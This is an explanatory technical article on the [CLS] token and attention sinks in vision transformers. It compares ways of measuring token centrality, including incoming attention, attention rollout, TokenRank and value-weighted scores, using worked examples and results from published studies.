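# [CLS], attention sinks and register tokens: which tokens act as global hubs in vision transformers

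## What is the [CLS] token, and what does it mean for a token to be a hub?

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that processes an image as a set of vectors called tokens. Most of the tokens start as small square patches of the image. The [CLS] token (short for "classification") is an extra token that doesn't correspond to any part of the image, and its final state is used to represent the whole image. In every layer the tokens exchange information through attention, and a few of them often receive far more attention than the rest. Whether those few act as hubs, gathering information about the whole image and passing it on, depends on the model and on how one defines a hub.

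### From an image to 197 tokens

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, a network designed for text, to images and changed little besides its input. Cutting a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into patches 16 pixels wide gives a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches, each holding 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns each patch into a patch token, a vector whose length is 768 in ViT-Base and 1,024 in ViT-Large. (ViT-B/16 means the Base size with 16-pixel patches.) The model puts the [CLS] token in front, which makes 197 tokens, and adds a learned position embedding to each one, because attention alone doesn't account for where a patch lies.

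[CLS] starts as the same learned vector for every image, so anything it later holds about a particular image must come from the patches. Fuller, Yassin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Thicker and Quicker* that this design reserves only 1/197 of the model's representational capacity for global information, and they doubt that this is a good split.

### What happens in a layer

The 197 tokens pass through a stack of identical layers, 12 in ViT-Base and 24 in ViT-Large. Each layer begins with attention, in the form that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, gave it. Learned linear maps compute three vectors from each token: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The query of token *i* and the key of token *j* determine how strongly *i* reads *j*, and the value is what *i* then receives:

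$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{m=1}^{197}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}\right)},\qquad o_i=\sum_{j=1}^{197}A_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The fraction on the left is the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Dividing by √*d* keeps the scores from growing with *d*, since very large scores would make the softmax's gradients so small that training would barely change the attention weights. These weights form a 197 × 197 table called the attention matrix.

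A layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own learned maps. ViT-Base has 12 heads with *d* = 64. The layer concatenates the heads' outputs and applies another linear map to combine them into one vector per token.

After attention comes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them. Before each of the two steps, LayerNorm standardises the numbers within each token's vector and applies a learned scale and shift. A residual connection then adds the result of the step to the token, so that the old content stays in place:

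$$z' = z+\mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(z)),\qquad z_{\text{next}} = z'+\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LayerNorm}(z'))$$

The MLP, LayerNorm and the residual connection act on each token separately. Information moves between tokens only in the attention step, so a token can be a hub only through the attention weights and the value vectors. If a head's output is close to zero, the residual connection carries the token forward almost unchanged.

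In *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026) stress that these operations apply the same maps, with the same learned weights, to [CLS] and the patches. [CLS] differs from the patches in its starting vector and in how training uses its final state.

### Where [CLS] came from, and how a model can do without it

Vision transformers took the [CLS] token from *BERT*, a language model (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). BERT places [CLS] at the start of every input and uses its final state to summarise the whole sequence in classification tasks. During pre-training, BERT used that state to predict whether the second of two passages really followed the first. Devlin and colleagues warned that without further training on a task, the vector is not a meaningful representation of a sentence. What the token summarises therefore depends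 on its training objective.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues kept the [CLS] token to stay close to the text model, and attached a small classifier to its final state. One advantage, according to *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023), is that the network maintains a global representation and refines it at every layer instead of assembling one at the end.

The usual alternative is average pooling, in which the model has no [CLS] token and the classifier receives the mean of the final patch tokens. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' first attempt at this performed very poorly, but they traced the failure to the learning rate. With a suitable one, the two designs worked about equally well. Others have since found pooling somewhat better. Beyer, Zhai and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Better plain ViT baselines for ImageNet-1k*, compared the designs in the small ViT-S/16, trained for three different lengths of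 time. *Conditional Positional Encodings for Vision Transformers* (2021) compared them in DeiT-tiny, a small ViT trained on ImageNet, and in CPVT-Ti, which encodes position differently. ImageNet here means the standard set of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Model | Accuracy with [CLS] (%) | Accuracy with average pooling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16, 90 epochs | 75.0 | 76.5 |
| ViT-S/16, 150 epochs | 76.9 | 78.5 |
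| ViT-S/16, 300 epochs | 78.2 | 80.0 |
| DeiT-tiny | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| CPVT-Ti | 73.4 | 74.9 |

The ViT-S/16 gaps come from changing one part of a recipe built around pooling, so they may partly reflect tuning, given how much the learning rate mattered earlier. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) found little difference between [CLS], average pooling and learned attention pooling. It dropped [CLS] to save memory. The large model had 256 patches, and adding a 257th token made the hardware pad the sequence to the next multiple of 128, which increased memory use by up to 50%.

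Image classification therefore does not need a dedicated global token, but whether a model has one affects where global information ends up. To see this effect, we need a way to test what information a token holds.

### Probes, dense tasks and the main model families

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor trained on the frozen features of a trained model. If a probe can classify the object in an image from a single token, that token holds information about the object in an easily readable form. This does not show that the model uses that information.

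In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021), Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues trained probes on single tokens of two ViT-B/32 models, using ten labelled images per ImageNet class. In the model with a [CLS] token, individual patch tokens classified the image poorly, even in the upper layers, because [CLS] had let them stay tied to their own locations. The other model used average pooling, which had made every patch token global, so a single patch token from the last layer did about as well as all of them pooled.

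Patch tokens are only relatively local, though. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) fitted probes at each layer of a CLIP ViT-L/14 and found that ordinary patch tokens held more information about the image's class than [CLS] did in the middle layers. [CLS] overtook them only in the final layers.

Dense tasks need an answer at each location, such as which object a pixel belongs to (segmentation) or how far away it is (depth estimation). These answers come from the patch tokens, so a patch token that has lost its local content hurts performance on these tasks even if the [CLS] token still classifies well.

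Results also vary with how a model was trained, and a few families recur in the literature:

- The original ViT and DeiT-III, a later training recipe for the same architecture, learn from class labels.
- CLIP learns to match images with their captions. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of it.
- DINO learns without labels, by making the network produce matching outputs for different crops of the same image.
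- DINOv2 extends DINO to larger models and more data, and adds a separate objective for the patch tokens.

Marouani and colleagues note that most training methods, including those of DeiT-III, CLIP and DINO, apply their loss to [CLS] alone. In these models, the loss trains patch tokens only through their contribution to [CLS], and no term rewards a patch token for describing its own patch.

### Collectors and sources

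The word "hub" runs together two roles that the attention matrix keeps apart. Row *i* shows which tokens *i* reads. Column *j* shows which tokens read *j*. A collector is a token that reads many others, and a source is a token that many others read. In this invented example with three patches, each row sums to one, as the softmax requires:

| Reader | [CLS] | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
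| [CLS] | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Patch 1 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Patch 2 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Patch 3 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.90 |
| Column mean | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

Here [CLS] collects information from other tokens but hardly supplies any. It attends evenly to all three patches, while almost no token attends to it. Patch 3 does the opposite, receiving 60% of all attention and attending to little besides itself. The column mean, or incoming attention, is the simplest of several measures of a token's centrality. It would rank Patch 3 first and [CLS] last, even though [CLS] is the only token in the table that draws evenly on the whole image. The weights alone don't establish either role, because what passes between two tokens is the weight multiplied by the value vector, so a large weight on a value vector near zero passes on almost nothing.

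To classify an image, [CLS] only needs to collect information from the other tokens. This is clearest in the last layer. *Spatial Priors via Space Filling Curves* (2026) explains that a classifier that uses [CLS] depends on one row of the attention matrix there, whereas one that uses average pooling depends on all of them. With a [CLS] classifier, the information patches receive from [CLS] in the last layer therefore has no effect on the predicted class. In earlier layers it can have one, because the patches may pass that information on in later layers.

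Some designs prevent [CLS] from passing information back to the patches. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021), in *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, argued that an ordinary ViT uses the same weights for two conflicting jobs, guiding the exchange between patches and summarising the image for the classifier. Their model, CaiT, first processes the patches without a [CLS] token. It then adds [CLS] for a final stage, in which [CLS] attends to the patches and itself while the patches stay fixed. Two layers of this "class attention" were enough. The best CaiT model reached 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet without outside data, though a new way of scaling the residual branches also contributed.

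Ordinary ViTs may also do most of their rewriting of [CLS] late in the network, even though they aren't built to. In a ViT-B/16, Raghu and colleagues compared the size of what the residual connection carries forward with the size of what each attention or MLP step adds. For [CLS], most of the state came through the residual connection in the first half of the network, and the added part made up a larger share in the second half.

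Other measurements also show a large column for [CLS]. Sun, Feng and Wang (2025), in *EDIT*, extracted the attention maps from all 12 layers of DeiT-III Small and Base and found that [CLS] received more than ten times as much attention as the other tokens did on average. With 197 tokens, a ratio of ten is only about 5% of all attention. The average could also hide a single patch that receives as much attention as [CLS]. Sun and colleagues suggest that patches may not need to read [CLS], and that doing so may even be harmful. In their architecture, [CLS] reads the patches at every layer but the patches never read it. This model consistently outperformed DeiT-III, but it also has extra layers for [CLS], so the gain can't be attributed solely to stopping the patches from reading [CLS].

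### The term "attention sink"

Sun and colleagues call the heavily read [CLS] an attention sink, a term from work on language models. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, wanted such models to handle very long texts while keeping only recent tokens in memory. When they kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose to 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens of the text plus the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their meaning hardly mattered.

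Xiao and colleagues attribute attention sinks to the softmax. Its weights must sum to one, so a token with nothing useful to attend to must still put its attention somewhere, and the first tokens are convenient because every later token can attend to them. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues note in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that the pattern was earlier called "null attention" and "no-op". They found almost 80% of attention on the first token in a typical prompt to Llama 405B, far above the roughly 5% that a tenfold ratio implies for [CLS]. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) measured unusually small value vectors at the first token, so the attention it receives adds little to the other tokens.

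The explanation only partly applies to images. The softmax is the same, but these language models let each token attend only to what came before it, whereas in a ViT all 197 tokens can attend to one another. Being first therefore doesn't make [CLS] visible to more tokens, and a patch can become the sink just as well. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, lists background patches as the typical sinks of vision transformers. It defines a sink as a token that is both heavily attended and uninformative. That assumes too much for vision models, because some of the patch tokens that attract the most attention may hold a good deal of information about the image. It is safer to define a sink by the attention it receives and to test separately what information it carries.

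## How is a token's centrality calculated from attention?

A token's centrality measures how important the token is in the exchange of information between tokens. One method, incoming attention, counts only the attention a token receives directly in one layer. Others follow attention from token to token, either through successive layers or by applying one layer's attention matrix repeatedly, and some also account for the size of the value vectors. Different methods can rank different tokens highest even when they start from the same matrix.

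In an invented example with four tokens, C is [CLS], A and B are ordinary patches, and S is a patch that receives a lot of attention.

| Reader | C | A | B | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| S | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

### Attention received in one layer

For a matrix with *n* tokens, the incoming attention of token *j* is the mean of its column:

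$$c_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_{ij}$$

These scores sum to one, so the average score is 1/*n*, or about 0.005 in a ViT with 197 tokens. In the example, the average is 0.25, and C and S tie at 0.375. Some papers use the column sum instead, which is *n* times larger and gives the same ranking.

C owes much of its score to the 0.6 that it gives itself. Self-attention moves nothing between tokens, so one can leave it out and average over the other readers only:

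$$c_j^{\text{others}}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i\neq j}A_{ij}$$

S now scores higher than C, 0.467 to 0.300. Including or excluding the diagonal of the matrix can therefore change which token a paper reports as the most central.

A stricter definition sets a threshold that every reader must meet. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, call token *s* an ε-sink for a chosen group of readers if each reader *i* in the group gives it at least 1 − ε of its attention:

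$$A_{is}\geq 1-\varepsilon$$

With ε = 0.4, S is a sink for A and B, which each give it 0.6. By the same threshold, C is a sink for itself and S. A single token in the group whose attention falls below the threshold breaks the condition, so Fesser and colleagues also use a continuous measure, sink strength, which is the mean of *A<sub>is</sub>* over the group. When the group contains every token, sink strength equals incoming attention. Neither definition explains why the token attracts attention.

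Many papers use only the [CLS] row of the last layer's attention, averaged over heads. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) calls this the most direct way to estimate a patch's relevance and attributes its wide use to its simplicity. In the example, the row gives 0.2 to S and 0.1 to each ordinary patch. It ranks patches only by how much [CLS] attends to them, and doesn't show whether they attend to [CLS].

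### Attention rollout

After the first layer, every token is already a mixture of several patches. When [CLS] attends to a patch token in layer 12, it reads whatever that token has collected by then, and the original patch may be only a small part of it. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace attention back to the input. They average the heads of each layer, average the result with the identity matrix *I* (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) to stand for the residual connection, and multiply the layers together with later layers on the left:

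$$\hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12A^{(l)}+\tfrac12 I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)}$$

Each entry *R<sub>ij</sub>* adds up all the paths by which input token *j* can reach final token *i*, and the weight of a path is the product of the weights along it. Suppose that the example has two layers with the same matrix. Averaging with the identity turns C's row into 0.8, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1. S can then reach C along four paths:

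- C reads itself in layer 2, having read S in layer 1: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.
- C reads A, which had read S: 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015.
- C reads B, which had read S: 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015.
- C reads S, which had kept its own content: 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055.

The total is 0.165, against 0.0775 for each ordinary patch.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer text model that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced the input words one at a time with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. Rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with these changes, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's [CLS] row. In a second model, a DistilBERT trained to recognise sentiment, they compared the scores with input gradients, another estimate of a word's influence. Rollout's correlation was 0.13, only slightly higher than the [CLS] row's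 0.09.

Rollout relies on simplifications, as its inventors warn. It gives the residual connection and the attention step equal weight in every layer, but Raghu and colleagues found that the balance for [CLS] changes with depth. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, note that it also leaves out the value vectors, the linear map that combines the heads, normalisation and the MLPs. An MLP can amplify or erase what a token has just received. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that, for vision transformers, rollout also produces the same map regardless of the class being explained.

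In a deep network, rollout may also stop being specific to [CLS]. Biccari and colleagues measure how similar the rows of *R* are with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the largest total difference between any two rows. It ranges from 0, when all rows are identical, to 1, when two rows have no overlap. In the example it falls from 0.75 after one layer to 0.50 after two. They show that when the coefficient is small, every row is close to the column means of *R*, so rollout from [CLS] and from a corner patch give almost the same scores. The coefficient fell with depth in the models they trained, which predict a person's age from a table of blood and other measurements. Multiplying matrices of this kind can itself make the rows similar, so they caution against treating similarity alone as a sign that the model has learned anything.

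### The stationary distribution

Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, apply a single attention matrix many times over. They treat it as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Imagine a walker who stands on token *i* and moves to token *j* with probability *A<sub>ij</sub>*. The walker goes from each reader to a token that it reads, so the walk runs against the flow of information. The stationary distribution π gives the share of time that the walker spends on each token in the long run:

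$$\pi^{\top}=\pi^{\top}A,\qquad \sum_{j}\pi_j=1$$

Erel and colleagues call this vector TokenRank. A token scores highly if tokens that themselves score highly attend to it.

The usual way to compute it is power iteration, which starts with equal scores for all tokens and multiplies by *A* until the scores stop changing. In the example:

| Step | C | A | B | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
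| 1 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.513 | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.263 |
| Limit | 0.515 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.263 |

The first step gives each token's incoming attention. Later steps break the tie in favour of C, because S gives 70% of its attention to C, while C gives only 20% of its attention to S. The ranking also depends on each token's attention to itself. If we set the diagonal to zero and rescale each row to sum to one, S leads C by 0.381 to 0.332.

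The limit has to be unique for the score to mean anything. The softmax gives every token some positive weight, which is enough in exact arithmetic, but a computer may round very small weights to zero and cut some tokens off from the rest. Erel and colleagues guard against this with a device from PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages. With a small probability 1 − α, the walker ignores the attention weights and jumps to a token chosen at random:

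$$A'_{ij}=\alpha A_{ij}+\frac{1-\alpha}{n},\qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

How fast the scores settle depends on the eigenvalues of *A*, the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks certain vectors. The largest is always 1 and corresponds to π. The size of the second largest, λ₂, determines how quickly the starting point stops mattering. In the example, λ₂ is 0.1, so the error shrinks roughly tenfold with each step. *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 1 − λ₂, which is larger when the scores settle faster.

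A chain that converges slowly can be a sign of structure in the image, because patches of the same object tend to attend to one another and the walker stays among them for a long time. In one head of DINO, Erel and colleagues measured a λ₂ of 0.44 for a photograph and 0.16 for random pixels.

Erel and colleagues use "hub" more narrowly, for tokens from which attention flows out, and call tokens that attract attention "authorities". An authority may therefore supply information to other tokens, and a hub may collect it. Row totals can't rank the hubs because every row sums to one, so the method rescales each column to sum to one, transposes the matrix and runs the same iteration. In the example, A and B then score 0.269 each, while C and S, which lead the incoming ranking, come last with 0.231 each. When Erel and colleagues used this method to segment images, the iteration usually ended up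 emphasising the background.

### Why the walk differs from the network

Averaging the matrix with the identity, as rollout does, has no effect on the stationary distribution:

$$\pi^{\top}\left(\tfrac12A+\tfrac12I\right)=\tfrac12\pi^{\top}+\tfrac12\pi^{\top}=\pi^{\top}$$

The walker now stays where it is on about half of the steps. This slows the walk (λ₂ in the example rises from 0.1 to 0.55) but doesn't change the share of time it spends on each token in the long run. The identity does change the probabilities after a finite number of steps. Two steps after starting at C, the walker is on S with probability 0.26 without the identity and 0.165 with it. Rollout can therefore represent the residual connection, though crudely, while the stationary distribution doesn't depend on it.

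A more basic difference is that the network uses each attention matrix only once. The MLP then changes every token, and the next layer computes a new matrix from new queries and keys. ViT-Base does this twelve times and never applies one matrix repeatedly until the result converges. The stationary distribution describes the structure of one matrix, and Erel and colleagues acknowledge that attention models only direct relationships between tokens.

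A few repetitions can nevertheless be useful. When they segmented images with the attention maps of FLUX, an image generator, accuracy was 80.6% after one step of outgoing attention, 84.1% after two and 79.3% after three. *AnchorFold* (Zuo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses six steps to rank the image tokens of scanned pages and decide which ones a document search engine should store. Using one step instead of six lowered its measure of search quality from 60.3 to 58.5, while going beyond six brought little or no consistent gain. Indirect attention evidently contains useful information, but neither result supports running the walk to its limit.

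### Including the value vectors

None of the measures so far takes account of what a token passes on. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector that it scales, after the value map and the head's share of the output map. Averaged over readers, this gives

$$w_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_{ij}\,\lVert v_j\rVert$$

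where ‖*v<sub>j</sub>*‖ is the length of that vector. Suppose that S has a value vector of length 0.05 and the other three tokens have length 1. S then drops from joint first place to last, with 0.375 × 0.05 = 0.019. Rollout would still credit S with more than twice as much influence on C as either ordinary patch, because it doesn't use the values.

| Measure | C | A | B | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
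| Incoming attention | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Incoming attention without self-attention | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.467 |
| [CLS] row | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Two-layer rollout from C | 0.680 | 0.0775 | 0.0775 | 0.165 |
| Stationary distribution | 0.515 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.263 |
| Incoming attention × value length | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.019 |

Large attention weights and short vectors do occur together in trained models. Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. [CLS], punctuation and [SEP] (which marks the end of a passage) received large attention weights but contributed little to the output. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS] and close to zero for ordinary words.

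Hong and colleagues use a variant called write mass, which adds up the attention a token receives and multiplies it by the squared length of the value vector:

$$\mathrm{WriteMass}(j)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_{ij}\,\lVert v_j\rVert^2$$

Squaring widens the differences between tokens. In the example, C scores 1.5 and S about 0.004. Combining write mass with TokenRank also accounts for indirect attention.

Length alone can mislead as well, since vectors may cancel out. If a reader gives two tokens equal weight and their value vectors are equally long but point in opposite directions, each looks important and together they add nothing. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore include direction. For reader *i* with output *o<sub>i</sub>*, the contribution of token *j* is

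$$c_{ij}=A_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i,v_j)$$

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The contributions to each output sum to 1, and a token whose contribution points away from the output gets a negative score.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the formula on four language models by setting the value vectors of the top-ranked tokens to zero and measuring how much worse the models predicted text. Predictions should worsen more when the ranking is better. Raw attention weights gave the worst ranking, multiplying by length improved it, and adding direction gave the best ranking for every model and removal rate. The main test exempted attention sinks because removing them distorted the comparison, so it only shows which measure best ranks the other tokens.

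For sinks, the size of the correction depends on the model. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined models that process images and text together. In several families, sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the output vector, so ranking tokens by attention alone would have greatly overstated their centrality. The same ranking would have been roughly right in some layers of Gemma-4, which limit how far back a token can attend, because sinks there had value vectors of ordinary size.

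### Averaging over heads

A layer of ViT-Base has twelve attention matrices, and most studies average them before or after computing a score. Averaging can hide a token that dominates only one or two heads. In DINOv2-Large, Fesser and colleagues found sinks in a small subset of heads. Some heads had a sink for nearly 80% of images, while heads next to them never did.

Wang, Dedhia and Jha (2023), in *Zero-TPrune*, argue that a token with a high score in one head is usually more informative than a token with middling scores in all of them, so they combine scores across heads with a root mean square. A token that scores 0.5 and 0 in two heads has the same mean as one that scores 0.25 in both, but it ranks higher because its root mean square is 0.35 rather than 0.25. They also discard heads whose scores vary too much or too little across tokens. Some heads gave very high scores to patches at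 the edge of the image, and others scored nearly all tokens alike.

Erel and colleagues instead weight each head by its λ₂, on the theory that slow mixing indicates structure. With these weights, a linear probe trained to classify images from DINOv2's TokenRank maps reached 72.4% accuracy, slightly better than the 71.6% with a plain average. A similar probe reached 93.3% when every head was kept separate, though part of that difference is probably because separate heads supply many more inputs.

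### Does TokenRank find the tokens that matter?

The 93.3% comes from the first of two experiments that compare TokenRank with simpler measures. Erel and colleagues used Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. For each image, they computed a map of patch scores in every head and layer, left out the [CLS] score, and trained a linear classifier to predict the class from the maps alone. All the models were ViT-Base size.

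| Map given to the classifier | DINOv2 (%) | DINO (%) | CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] row | 95.11 | 79.92 | 74.90 |
| TokenRank | 93.27 | 77.50 | 76.13 |
| Column sum | 91.34 | 75.52 | 75.80 |
| Row of the centre patch | 79.01 | 65.81 | 69.96 |
| Row of a random token | 67.60 | 66.78 | 59.87 |

TokenRank gave about two points higher classification accuracy than the column sum in the DINO models and 0.3 points higher in CLIP. The [CLS] row gave still higher accuracy in the DINO models, whose training shapes [CLS] directly, but not in CLIP. The classifier's input contained only where attention fell, not the tokens, so the outline of the object could have been enough to identify its class. High accuracy therefore doesn't mean that the top-ranked tokens contain information about the class.

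The second experiment tested whether classification depends on those tokens. Erel and colleagues took 5,000 ImageNet images and hid a growing share of patches in the order each measure ranked them. To hide a patch, they set its column to minus infinity before the softmax, so that no token could attend to it and the remaining weights grew to sum to one. They did this in all heads but only in the first half of the layers, because masking more layers made accuracy fall too steeply to compare the measures. Each measure's score is the area under the curve of accuracy, relative to that of the intact model, as more patches are hidden. A lower score means that the measure picked patches that matter more for classification.

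| Order of masking | DINOv2 | DINO | CLIP | Supervised ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenRank | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| [CLS] | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| Column sum | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Random token | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

TokenRank did best in every family, with the clearest lead in DINOv2. In the supervised models, the column sum was almost as good, so one step already gives most of the useful ranking.

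The experiment is weaker evidence about hubs than it might seem, because it compared only patches. Erel and colleagues never masked [CLS], or the register tokens in their DINOv2 models, because removing them made accuracy collapse. They mention that [CLS] ranked first in almost all heads and layers, so the test excluded the token that the measure rated most central.

The collapse also doesn't prove that [CLS] supplies information to the patches. Hiding its column both stops [CLS] from attending to itself and shifts every other token's attention away from [CLS] to the remaining tokens. If a head's unneeded attention had been going to [CLS], this shift could do damage even if [CLS] had supplied no information. The same problem applies to masking a patch that acts as a sink.

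### Using centrality to remove tokens

The computation required for attention grows with the square of the number of tokens, so dropping some of them partway through makes a model faster. A practical test of a centrality measure is therefore whether it identifies tokens the model doesn't need.

Wang and colleagues built Zero-TPrune for this purpose before TokenRank existed, and their "Weighted Page Rank" is the same power iteration on one layer's matrix. Zero-TPrune keeps the highest-scoring tokens and needs no further training. On DeiT-S, a small ViT, it cut arithmetic operations by 34.7%, raised speed by 45.3%, and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points. But the ranking sometimes placed background patches above the main object, because similar patches in large areas of background can build up high scores by attending to one another. The method therefore removes near-duplicates before the final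 ranking.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ASAP*, take almost the opposite view of a high score. They assume that the patch that accumulates the most attention lies in the background, and they use it as a reference point for finding other background patches. Their method has four steps:

1. Average each layer's matrix with the identity, as in rollout, and multiply the layers together.
2. Stop at the first layer where some patch has a column sum above 7, which is seven times the average. Take the patch with the largest entry in the [CLS] row as the sink.
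3. Compare every token's row in the accumulated matrix with the sink's row. The Euclidean distance between the two is called the diffusion distance.
4. Divide the tokens into six bands by distance, and merge the band nearest the sink into a single token.

Step 2 considers only patches, so ASAP, like the masking experiment, sets [CLS] aside when it looks for the most central token.

On DeiT-Base, this lowered accuracy from 81.80% to 81.68% while cutting operations by 35% and raising speed by 48%. Accuracy was 79.43% when the method used a single layer's matrix instead of the accumulated one, and 77.64% when it used a randomly chosen patch as the reference point. The sink's position therefore helps identify redundant patches, whatever the sink itself contains. On DeiT-Small, Lee and colleagues report a loss of 0.13 points for ASAP and 0.40 for Zero-TPrune, though Zero-TPrune gained slightly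 more speed.

Lee and colleagues describe their accumulated matrix as a record of how information flows, but they multiply the layers in the opposite order from Abnar and Zuidema, with the earliest on the left. The product therefore includes paths in which token *i* attends to *k* in layer 1 and *k* attends to *j* in layer 2. No information passes from *j* to *i* along such a path, because *i* attends to *k* before *k* attends to *j*. The matrix can still group tokens with similar attention patterns, which is enough for pruning, but it doesn't trace information back to its source the way rollout tries to.

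The method also relies on the sink being in the background. Lee and colleagues sorted the ImageNet validation images into ten groups by how much of each image lies outside the labelled objects. In the group with the least background, accuracy fell by 0.56 points, compared with 0.14 overall. In such images the sink has to form on the object, and ASAP then merges part of the object.

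## Is [CLS] the most central token at every depth?

In several widely used vision transformers, [CLS] is the most central token in the early layers but not in the later ones. Patches attend to [CLS] less with depth, and in some models a few patches become the main attention sinks. [CLS] gains most of its information about the image in those later layers, so it has the least image information to pass on to other tokens in the layers where it is most central.

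### CLS Centrality from the first layer to the last

*Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) measured the centrality of [CLS] in every layer of ViT-S/16, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 on 50,000 ImageNet images. The method averages each layer's heads into one attention matrix *P* and computes π, the stationary distribution of the same random walk that TokenRank uses. CLS Centrality is the entry of π for [CLS].

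A second measure, the Attention Consensus Index (ACI), describes the matrix as a whole:

$$\mathrm{ACI}=1-\sigma_2\left(\Pi^{1/2}P\,\Pi^{-1/2}\right)$$

Here Π is a matrix with π on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and σ₂ is the second-largest singular value, one of the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors. The index is close to 1 when all tokens distribute their attention in nearly the same way, because the walker's position then stops depending on its starting point almost at once.

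The table shows selected layers, counted from 0. If all 197 tokens had equal shares, each would have about 0.005. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear probe that predicts the image's class from [CLS] after each layer.

| Model and layer | CLS Centrality | Multiple of an equal share | ACI | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, layer 0 | 0.458 | 90 | 0.634 | 3.0 |
| ViT-S, layer 6 | 0.047 | 9.3 | 0.528 | 34.0 |
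| ViT-S, layer 8 | 0.009 | 1.8 | 0.662 | 45.9 |
| ViT-S, layer 11 (last) | 0.018 | 3.5 | 0.937 | 78.8 |
| ViT-B, layer 0 | 0.502 | 99 | 0.738 | 2.3 |
| ViT-B, layer 4 | 0.305 | 60 | 0.520 | 26.4 |
| ViT-B, layer 7 | 0.053 | 10 | 0.566 | 48.9 |
| ViT-B, layer 11 (last) | 0.004 | 0.8 | 0.914 | 84.2 |
| ViT-L, layer 0 | 0.373 | 73 | 0.889 | 2.1 |
| ViT-L, layer 7 | 0.289 | 57 | 0.621 | 26.2 |
| ViT-L, layer 19 | 0.004 | 0.8 | 0.904 | 65.5 |
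| ViT-L, layer 20 | 0.049 | 9.7 | 0.939 | 74.5 |
| ViT-L, layer 23 (last) | 0.010 | 2.0 | 0.955 | 85.5 |

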